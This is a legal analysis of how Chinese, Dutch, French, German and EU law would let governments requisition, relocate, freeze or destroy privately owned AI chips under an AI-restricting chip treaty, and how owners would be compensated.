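### The Mobilization Law before and after August 2026

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 covers equipment directly. The Standing Committee adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, which took effect on October 1. The revision was the first update since 2010, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026).

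Under Article 13 of the official text, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the Standing Committee may decide on general or partial mobilization when a threat arises to the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". The president then issues the mobilization order. Under Article 14, if the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, may take the necessary measures themselves and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

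Once the state has decided to mobilize, governments at county level and above may take civilian resources if reserves cannot meet the need in time. An earlier draft of the law, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals use for production, services or daily life. An AI chip in a cloud company's data center is clearly equipment used for services.

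The draft also sets out the procedure, much of which dates from 2010. Military units, the armed police or the militia state what they need, and the local government collects the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt. Household necessities, homes and the essential supplies of nurseries and welfare institutions are exempt. After use, the government must restore the property's original function and return it. It must compensate the owner for direct economic loss and for anything it has lost or cannot repair.

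Article 63 of the final law goes further than the draft by allowing governments to "expropriate" civilian resources as well as requisition them. 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026) reports that the word was controversial because people generally take it to mean the state will not return the property. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) that the revision would probably let China requisition civilian assets for military purposes short of war.

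Both changes matter, but both have precedents in earlier law. The National Defense Law, which the Standing Committee revised in 2020, already listed "development interests" among the grounds for mobilization, as the English text in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) shows. Article 51 of that law let the state expropriate or requisition equipment for mobilization, with fair and reasonable compensation for direct economic loss. The 2010 version of the Mobilization Law, in the copy posted as 潮州市人民政府's *中华人民共和国国防动员法*, required only a threat to security, not a war. The revision of the Mobilization Law mainly puts the wider powers into the law that local officials use to carry out a mobilization.

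Article 26 of the Mobilization Law also applies in peacetime. It makes surveys of the country's mobilization resources part of official statistics and requires the organizations surveyed to supply accurate data. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026) quotes two academic experts who call this a new statutory duty. Officials could use such a survey to find out how many accelerators each cloud company has, without first ordering mobilization. Article 7, on data services, tells the state to collect closely related data "in accordance with law", so officials would still need another rule to rely on. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) therefore goes too far when it claims that Article 7 allows the state to collect any closely related data from any Chinese entity.

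### Sudden emergencies

The Emergency Response Law, which the Standing Committee revised in June 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that happen suddenly and cause or may cause serious harm. Governments at county level and above, and their departments, may requisition equipment, facilities, sites and vehicles for urgent needs. They must return the property promptly and pay fair and reasonable compensation for its use, damage or loss. The response must be proportionate to the likely harm, and when several measures are suitable, officials should choose the one that does the least damage to people's rights.

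| Law | What triggers it | Who may order it | What happens to the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Article 245 | Urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control | Officials whom another statute empowers | The state returns it after use |
| Emergency Response Law, 2024 | A sudden disaster, accident, health or security incident | Governments at county level and above, and their departments | The state returns it after use |
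| National Defense Law, 2020 | National defense mobilization | The state, under other statutes | The state may return it or take title |
| Mobilization Law, 2026 | A threat for which the state has decided to mobilize | Governments at county level and above | The state may return it or take title |

### Whether a chip treaty fits any trigger

China's Emergency Response Law applies to sudden events, and a treaty that takes months to negotiate is not one. The law might cover a banned training run already under way, if officials classed it as an accident or a public security incident. They could then requisition equipment they needed to deal with it, such as network hardware or a secure building. Taking every accelerator in the country to prevent a future accident would stretch the law, and officials would have to return the chips when the emergency ended.

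The Mobilization Law's trigger is easier to satisfy. The Standing Committee could decide that uncontrolled AI threatens China's security or development interests, and nobody could challenge that decision in court. The law's purpose is a greater obstacle. Article 2 defines mobilization as turning economic and social strength into defense strength, and the procedure for taking property starts with a request from a military unit. The treaty is meant to stop people from using the chips, so China would have much the same difficulty as a US president who invoked the Defense Production Act.

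Article 19 also requires the state to end its measures once the threat has passed, which may suit a war better than an open-ended agreement. Mobilization would also alarm other countries. If China announced a national defense mobilization to carry out an arms-limitation treaty, the United States might reasonably wonder whether China was preparing for war instead.

A new statute would be cleaner, and China could pass one quickly. The Standing Committee both ratifies treaties and passes laws, so it could approve a chip treaty and its implementing statute in the same session. In the United States, the treaty and the statute would need separate votes.

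The State Council could do part of the work by regulation, requiring companies to register accelerators, obtain a licence for large clusters and put new ones only at approved sites. It issued a similar regulation for the Chemical Weapons Convention in December 1995, more than a year before the Convention took effect, to control the production, trade and use of listed chemicals.

The Legislation Law normally requires a statute, rather than a regulation, to authorize officials to take the chips. However, the legislature or its Standing Committee may authorize the State Council to regulate first on a matter that no statute covers, normally for no more than five years. The State Council could then issue surrender rules before lawmakers had agreed on a permanent law. The State Council and the Central Military Commission could also issue detailed rules on mobilizing chips, as they did for civilian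 ships, vehicles and aircraft in 2003 under the National Defense Law, but those rules would apply only after a decision to mobilize.

### Payment and court review

None of these laws has a price formula for computers. The defense laws tie payment to *direct* economic loss, although the phrase "fair and reasonable" sounds close to the American rule of market value. The replacement price of a used accelerator should count in a permanent taking, but rental income lost during a temporary taking probably would not.

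If a Chinese counterpart of the example firm, with 100,000 accelerators worth $3 billion, lost the use of them for a year, their resale value might fall by $600 million and the company might lose $876 million in income. The company could reasonably argue that the lost resale value was a direct loss, although officials might answer that chips lose value with age wherever they are. The company would have little chance of recovering the income.

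Under Article 9 of the revised Mobilization Law, central and local budgets share mobilization costs according to their responsibilities. If the state expropriated 20,000 of the company's accelerators, a poor county that hosted them might have to help pay the $600 million in compensation. Its officials would have good reason to undervalue the chips or pay late, so a chip statute should make the central government pay.

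An owner can ask the government above the one that issued the requisition order to reconsider it, usually within 60 days. This is a formal version of what happened in Dali. The Administrative Litigation Law also expressly lets owners challenge decisions on expropriation, requisition and compensation in court within six months. Filing a case does not normally suspend the order, but a judge may suspend it if the owner would suffer irreparable loss and a pause would not harm the public interest.

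The same law bars suits over acts of state in national defense and foreign affairs, and over rules that apply to the public generally. A company could therefore challenge a county's order to hand over particular machines, for instance because officials miscounted them or had no authority over the site, but not the decision to mobilize, the treaty or the State Council's regulation. The April draft would also have paused litigation and compensation proceedings that could not continue normally because of a mobilization order.

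China's State Compensation Law covers unlawful expropriation and requisition, so an owner does not lose its claim because the wrong official signed the order. The American steel and gold cases left owners exposed on this point. The Chinese law's practical value is less certain. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes the Chinese judiciary as not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, and a judge would hesitate to rule against a program that the party leadership had endorsed.

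Discipline within the government may constrain officials more than lawsuits do, since a county chief may well fear dismissal more than being sued. The draft revision required superiors to punish officials who refuse to register requisitioned property or issue receipts for it, or who fail to return it or pay for it.

### State-owned computing centers and instructions to companies

China could consolidate many chips without requisitioning them, because the state already owns a substantial share of the country's computing capacity. National supercomputing centers, city-funded AI computing centers and the three state-controlled telecom operators all run large facilities. The state could move or switch off these machines by an internal decision, though the telecom operators also have outside shareholders.

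The state also influences where companies build. In 2022 it completed the plan for "East Data, West Computing", with eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters, many of them in inland provinces with cheap power. China's new five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has a chapter on the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. These programs aim at expansion, but a government could use their sites and administrative system for consolidation.

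Private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own large fleets of AI chips, and officials often steer them with instructions instead of formal orders. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that state-funded data centers less than 30% complete had received instructions to remove any installed foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. Telling data centers to remove installed chips is close to a relocation order, though it involved no requisition. The government had leverage over these centers because it funded them, and it would lack that leverage over a fully private center.

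A harsher example is the campaign against bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers earn digital currency by solving mathematical puzzles. After the State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021, Sichuan province gave power companies two days in June to cut off 26 suspected mines. Owners kept their machines, and many sold them or shipped them abroad. In December 2021 a Beijing court refused a company's claim for about 278 bitcoins, holding that the mining contract was void because it harmed the public interest.

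The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44% in May 2021 to zero in July, but recovered to about a fifth by January 2022. The zero was probably inaccurate, because some miners may have hidden their location. If a government cut the power to large AI data centers, some owners might likewise secretly move their chips elsewhere.

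Informal instructions favor officials over owners. Courts do not hear suits over "administrative guidance" because companies are, in theory, free to ignore it, and guidance carries no right to compensation. In practice, a company that depends on the same officials for permits, electricity and state contracts will rarely ignore it.

### The three orders for a private Chinese cloud company

Officials would probably first instruct the example firm's Chinese counterpart to move its chips. If the company complied, it would keep title and pay for the move, and it would have no formal decision to challenge in court. A State Council regulation could make the move compulsory by licensing clusters only at approved sites. The company might argue that this amounted to requisition, for which the Legislation Law requires a statute. This argument would be much stronger if officials ran the new site and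 controlled the chips. But courts cannot annul a State Council regulation, so the company would have to raise the argument with the legislature or the State Council.

The government would need a decision to mobilize or a new statute to order the company to surrender its chips. Without either, a county could perhaps requisition some machines for a sudden emergency, but it could not keep them. If the state had mobilized, the company would have to hand over the chips. Under the April draft, a company that refused would first be given a deadline, then be forced to comply and possibly fined. Its 200 sites might fall under dozens of county governments, each issuing its own receipts and deciding its own compensation.

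Destruction has the weakest legal basis. None of the four laws in the table authorizes officials to destroy lawful goods as an end in itself, although they allow for goods being lost in use. China's animal epidemic law, however, lets officials kill healthy-looking livestock to stop a disease and requires the government to compensate the owners. That law is a better model for chips than the American cedar case, in which Virginia paid nothing for the trees. Congress and the Standing Committee could each decide to pay even if their courts did not require it.

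### A foreign-owned data center

China's mobilization rules cover equipment that any organization owns or uses. That would include, for example, 10,000 accelerators worth $300 million that a Japanese company owned in a Shanghai data center. Yang Tai-yuan, a Taiwanese security analyst, said authorities could expropriate or requisition foreign-invested companies as well as private Chinese ones, and called the law a "blank check" against foreign firms.

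He is right about coverage, but the government would still have to pay. Under the Foreign Investment Law, which took effect in 2020, the state may expropriate or requisition a foreign investment only in special circumstances and in the public interest, and must promptly pay fair and reasonable compensation. For expropriation, the State Council's implementing regulation also requires compensation at market value and equal treatment, and allows the investor to seek reconsideration or sue. On paper, the Japanese company therefore has a clearer right to market value than its Chinese competitor.

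It could also rely on a 2012 investment agreement among China, Japan and South Korea. The agreement requires compensation at fair market value when the expropriation is announced or when it occurs, whichever is earlier, and excludes price changes caused by early news of the expropriation. The company could take a dispute to international arbitration. An American owner would not have this option because the United States and China have no investment treaty, so the chip treaty would need its own terms on compensation.

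Foreign owners also face a risk that Chinese companies normally do not. The 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows ministries to seize or freeze property in China that belongs to people or organizations they have listed for taking part in discriminatory measures against the country. The ministries' decisions are final, so a listed company could not sue. If the US government froze Chinese-owned chips in Virginia, Chinese officials could move quickly against an American company's servers in Shanghai. Seizure under this law does not transfer title, but the machines would lose most of their value during the dispute, as they would under an American freeze.

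In some cases, the foreign company doesn't own the chips. Amazon sold the physical equipment of its Beijing cloud region to its Chinese partner, Sinnet, in 2017. If officials ordered those servers moved, the order would go to Sinnet as the Chinese owner, and Amazon would have to rely on its contract to recover any loss.

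## The Dutch order over Nexperia and the powers of the European Union

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an emergency order to Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. The order gave the state control only over certain company decisions. The government did not take any chips, factories or shares, although many news reports described the order as a seizure.

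In the EU, the power to requisition goods belongs to the member states, under their own laws. EU law limits how they use it and lets the Commission, the EU's executive body, issue a few crisis orders of its own.

### What the order forbade

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI accelerators. Wingtech bought it in 2018, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, Karremans wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had improperly moved production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. In a second letter, the ministry added that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough know-how had left.

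Karremans relied on the Goods Availability Act, which no Dutch minister had used since parliament passed it in 1952. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that his order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply chain, and regular production continued. Karremans told parliament that the order was not a takeover and that the state acted as a supervisor.

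The United States had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies one day earlier, and Wingtech was on the blacklist. China Daily's *Talks prompt Dutch action on Nexperia* cites analysts who thought the extension could have triggered the Dutch order. Karremans wrote that he had not acted on any other country's instructions.

### The company court's separate measures

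On October 1, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run. After an emergency hearing on October 7, the court suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator.

These measures took more control from Wingtech than the minister's order did, but they also stopped short of confiscation. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its February 2026 ruling, says the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding", Wingtech's holding company. Yuching temporarily lost its majority of votes but kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information. The court added that the minister's order played no role in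 its decision.

### China's response and the position in November 2026

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where workers cut, package and test the chips. On October 4, 2025, China began requiring export licences for everything Nexperia's Chinese sites shipped. Customers ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production of some cars. After the United States and China announced an agreement on the exports, Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill".

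Nexperia still had to tell the minister when it moved production equipment or know-how between its sites. The order could last at most one year, so it expired at the end of September 2026 unless the suspension paused that period.

The court's measures remain in force, and the company has in effect split in two. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plants, and Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026. Wingtech said it might bring a claim under an investment treaty, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A court in Dongguan, China, froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company.

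On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw some of its claims in Dongguan, with fines of up to €300 million. It also let the court-appointed officials look for outside investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accused the officials of planning an "expropriation" that would reduce it to a minority owner outside China. The officials deny this and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. Wingtech plans to appeal and claims that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

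The Dutch state and court could control Nexperia's decisions in Nijmegen, but not its plants in China. A government that ordered a cloud company to move its chips would have the same problem with data centers abroad, and might also face retaliation against companies uninvolved in the order. China's export licensing hurt carmakers across Europe within weeks, long before any court could have decided what Wingtech was owed. If China were a party to the chip treaty, it would have less reason to retaliate.

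### Whether the 1952 Act could move AI chips

The Goods Availability Act reaches further than the Nexperia order did. As enacted in the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), it covers all goods, and any minister may use it with the economics minister's agreement. A minister may forbid an owner to change a good, its location or its use, and may also order the owner to make such changes, which is close to a power to order relocation.

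Parliament has since changed the purpose of the Act from war and related circumstances to "preparation for emergencies". A member of the lower house asked which emergency had justified the Nexperia order (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The current wording probably allows a minister to act before any emergency has begun. According to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2025), orders from the economics ministry will generally concern economic security, as part of national security.

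Suppose the example firm kept 10,000 accelerators, worth $300 million, near Amsterdam. A minister could plausibly forbid the firm to ship them out of the country while officials made an inventory, the same kind of order Nexperia received. An order to move them to a monitored Dutch site would be harder to defend, but the minister could argue that the chips would be safer there and still available to Dutch users. An Act about keeping goods available could hardly justify permanently disabling or destroying the chips.

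The Act does not transfer title. The government explained in the bill's explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van Toelichting*) that it wanted to keep goods available without the expense of requisitioning and storing them. But it thought it fair to compensate owners, and the Act requires the state to pay for damage that an order causes. An owner who disagrees with the compensation offered has two months to ask a special commission for a final decision. The example firm would therefore have a better claim to compensation for a mere freeze in Amsterdam than in Virginia, where courts rarely treat a freeze as a taking.

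The Netherlands has a separate Requisition Act of 1962 for permanent transfers. The Staatsblad's *Besluit van 18 mei 1966* (1966) sets rules for calculating compensation when the state requisitions ownership of movable goods or the right to use them.

### Requisition laws in France and Germany

France's defense code, which parliament revised on this point in 2023, lets the cabinet requisition people, goods and services by decree. The cabinet can do so only in response to a present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation, its people, its territory or its institutions, or a threat that justifies carrying out France's international defense commitments. The last ground might cover a chip treaty if France treated it as a defense agreement, which could give a French government a stronger legal basis than an American president has under the Defense Production Act. French requisition law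 has traditionally paid owners for direct material losses but not for lost profit.

Germany's federal requisition law, the *Bundesleistungsgesetz* of 1956, lets authorities demand movable goods, buildings and services for defense or to avert an imminent danger to the existence of the state or its democratic order. They may do so only if they cannot meet the need in time by other reasonable means. The only international agreements the law mentions are those on foreign troops stationed in Germany. A German chip program would probably need a new statute.

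Article 14 of the German constitution would then require the statute to specify the type and extent of compensation. A law that ordered owners to surrender accelerators and left payment to a later decision would be invalid. Germany's Constitutional Court also held in 1981 that an owner may not accept an unlawful expropriation and claim money afterwards, so the example firm would have to challenge the order quickly.

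National powers can also harm other countries. In March 2020, France requisitioned masks to fight the coronavirus, including millions that the Swedish company Mölnlycke kept in Lyon for customers in several countries. France released some of them after Sweden protested. The dispute resembles the one between Dali and Chongqing, except that no higher government could simply order France to return the masks.

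Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union leaves each member state's system of property ownership to that state, so a state can nationalize an industry or keep it private. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that Article 345 does not exempt national property rules from the EU's rules on free movement. If the Netherlands forbade the example firm to move its chips to Germany, the Dutch government would have to show that the ban served a legitimate aim, such as public security, and went no further than necessary.

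### What an EU priority order can demand

The European Union adopted the Chips Act in 2023 in response to the global chip shortage that stopped European car factories after 2020. If a shortage seriously threatens critical sectors such as health care or energy, the Commission can propose a crisis stage, which begins only if the governments in the Council activate it. The Commission can then issue priority-rated orders, which require a manufacturer to make particular chips ahead of its other commitments, at a fair and reasonable price. The manufacturer is not liable to other customers for the resulting delays.

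These orders mainly apply to new plants with a special status under the Act, and to companies that accepted the possibility of such orders when they took public money. They resemble a recapture clause in a nuclear licence, because the company knows the condition before it invests. They concern production, so they do not apply to accelerators that a cloud company has already installed. A treaty to restrict AI would also not create the shortage that the Act requires.

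The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026, was a response to the export bans and border closures of the pandemic. Once the Council declares an emergency, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize the supply of crisis-relevant goods. A company may decline and explain why, but it is bound once it accepts. The Act largely leaves semiconductors to the Chips Act. Neither law lets the Commission take chips from a data center or order their owner to move them.

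| Power | Who decides | What it can demand | Does it reach installed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | A minister | Leave goods as they are, or change their location or use | Yes, but title does not pass |
| French defense code | The cabinet, by decree | Goods, services and labor | Yes, if the threat qualifies |
| German federal requisition law | Designated authorities | Movable goods, buildings and services | Yes, if the danger qualifies |
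| EU Chips Act | The Commission, after the Council activates the crisis stage | Priority production of new chips | No |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | The Commission, in an emergency the Council has declared | Priority supply, which a company may refuse | No |

### Fair balance and fair compensation

All EU members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty enforced by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 1 of its first protocol protects possessions. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the court held that a state must strike a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights. Stockholm had held permits to expropriate two properties for 23 and 8 years without using them, while building bans also applied. The judges found, by ten votes to nine, that the owners had borne an excessive burden. An owner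 of frozen accelerators could make the same argument after a much shorter delay.

Whether the state must compensate the owner, and how much, is part of that balance. The court has held that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value, but that important public aims can justify paying less than market value. Only exceptional circumstances justify paying nothing. The court found such circumstances in 2005, in a case about land in eastern Germany that people had inherited through gaps in the law during reunification.

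*Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) shows how much freedom governments have in setting compensation. Britain nationalized aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and based compensation on what their shares would have been worth in the six months before the February 1974 election. Some companies had become much more valuable before the state took them over, but the court found no violation. A chip statute that based compensation on prices from before the treaty's announcement would fit this precedent well.

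Under the American rule in the raisin case, the government owes full market value for goods it takes. Suppose Germany took 10,000 accelerators worth $300 million from a German company and paid $210 million. German courts allow the legislature to set compensation below market value, and the European Court of Human Rights might accept the lower amount if Germany gave good reasons for it. An American court would very likely award the remaining $90 million. But the European test can require payment for a severe restriction that an American court would treat as ordinary regulation.

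Foreign owners may be entitled to more compensation. The protocol also refers to the general principles of international law, which the Strasbourg court applies only to foreigners. A 1954 treaty between the United States and Germany entitles American companies to compensation equivalent to any property taken from them. The example firm could therefore claim the full $300 million in Frankfurt even if its German competitor could not.

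Orders to destroy chips raise a separate problem. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the destruction of a schoolbook that an English court had found obscene. It treated the destruction as control of the use of property, reasoning that states commonly destroy things that a court has lawfully judged illicit and dangerous. That reasoning would apply more readily to chips used in an illegal training run than to the idle chips of a company that had broken no law.

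The EU has its own property guarantee in Article 17 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The state may take possessions only in the public interest and under a law, and must pay fair compensation "in good time". The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law. It would therefore cover a requisition that carried out an EU regulation on chips, but not a purely national one.

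The government's best EU precedent for destruction without payment is *Booker Aquaculture* (2003). In the 1990s, British officials ordered two fish farms to kill their stock to control disease, under rules that implemented an EU directive, and paid them no compensation. The Court of Justice held that this did not violate the farms' right to property, partly because the measures were urgent and let the farms restock sooner. The judgment came before the Charter was binding. It would also be weak authority against the example firm because, unlike diseased fish, the firm's accelerators would be in working order, and the firm could not simply buy new ones after a treaty had restricted them.

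### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

The 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, made the Community the owner of all "special fissile materials" in its civilian industry, including plutonium-239 and enriched uranium but not natural uranium. Euratom shares its institutions with the EU but remains legally separate. The Commission can inspect the material, while companies have an "unlimited right of use and consumption" of material they have properly acquired. A power company can buy fuel, burn it in a reactor and sell what it doesn't need, so it has most of the practical benefits of ownership.

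The rights of use depend on obeying the inspection rules. Commission inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, or in an urgent case issue one itself and seek approval afterwards. Penalties start with a warning and can rise to a maximum of four months under outside management, and finally to withdrawal of the material. Military material is largely exempt, which allowed France to build nuclear weapons.

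As under the American law of 1946, ownership of AI chips could change without anyone moving them. A new law could make the EU the owner of the example firm's 10,000 accelerators in Frankfurt and let the firm keep using them where they are. Nobody could then lawfully export or sell the hardware itself without the EU's agreement, and the EU could recall it without a new expropriation. If the firm went bankrupt, its creditors could not take the chips.

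Four problems make Euratom a poor model for existing chips:

- Like the American government in 1946, the Community had few private owners to compensate, which is not true of chips. The firm could claim compensation for losing title, and the more restrictions the law placed on its use, the larger the claim would be.
- A right to unlimited use would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Euratom inspectors check that companies use material as they declared. The MIRI draft would also restrict the use itself.
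- As with a surrender order, the law would need a rule for lenders, such as a claim on the firm's right of use.
- The Community's title rests on a founding treaty that every member state ratified. The EU probably could not do the same for chips through ordinary legislation, because Article 345 leaves property systems to the members. Amending the EU treaties would require the agreement of all 27 countries.

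When Britain left Euratom, the withdrawal agreement had to end the Community's ownership of fissile material on British territory. A chip law modelled on Euratom would need a similar rule for a member state that left.

Euratom's inspection rules are worth copying even without the ownership. They give one international authority direct access to private sites in every member state, with a judge available within days. Under a 1973 agreement, Euratom inspectors work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that checks for diversion of nuclear material to weapons. EU chip inspectors could work with the Coalition Technical Body in the same way.

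### How the EU and its members would join a chip treaty

A chip treaty would involve powers divided between the EU and its members. The EU controls trade policy, including most export rules, and shares power over the internal market with its members. Its founding treaties leave national security to each member. The usual solution is a mixed agreement, which the EU and all its members sign. The Commission would negotiate for the EU, the European Parliament would have to consent, and each country would ratify under its own constitution.

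In 1978 the Court of Justice ruled that member states could join a convention on protecting nuclear material only if Euratom joined too, for the parts within its powers. Negotiators of a chip treaty would therefore have to let the EU sign as well as states, and specify which of them is responsible for a missed deadline.

Ratification could be slow. The EU's trade agreement with Canada began to apply provisionally in 2017, and years later several national parliaments had still not approved it. Provisional application would let the EU apply the parts within its own powers, such as export rules, before every country had ratified, but it would not let the Commission order a French company to hand over its chips.

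The treaty would bind the EU and its members once they joined, but, as in the United States, a court would probably not enforce it directly against the example firm. The EU could therefore pass a regulation, which binds companies in all 27 countries without separate national statutes. The regulation could set the same rules on registration, licensing and approved sites that China's State Council could issue. Member states would designate the sites and issue any surrender orders under national laws, which contain the powers to take property.

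An ordinary regulation would take far longer than the 120 days in the MIRI draft. The Chips Act took effect in September 2023, 19 months after the Commission proposed it. In a crisis, the Council can act much faster under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, without the Parliament's approval. In 2022, it adopted emergency rules on saving gas 16 days after the Commission proposed them. Article 122 covers severe supply difficulties and exceptional events, and a chip owner could argue that a treaty governments had negotiated for months was neither. It would be safer to pass the regulation before the treaty took effect.

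Europe could consolidate some chips without taking them from anyone. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body run by the EU, its members and other partners, owns or co-owns several of Europe's largest supercomputers, including one in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The Commission also plans to support "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, as many as the example firm owns. It could make inspection and recall a condition of that support, as it did with accepting priority orders for subsidized chip plants.

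The regulation would need a single formula for compensating private owners of chips. If France paid only for direct losses while another country paid full market value, owners would have a reason to ship their accelerators across an open border before the orders arrived. The EU could prevent that with a short standstill like the one the Dutch imposed on Nexperia, under which owners could keep using their chips but not move them. It would also have to decide whether compensation came from the EU budget or from the countries hosting the data centers. Ireland and the Netherlands, which host many foreign-owned data centers, would have good reason to insist that the EU pay.
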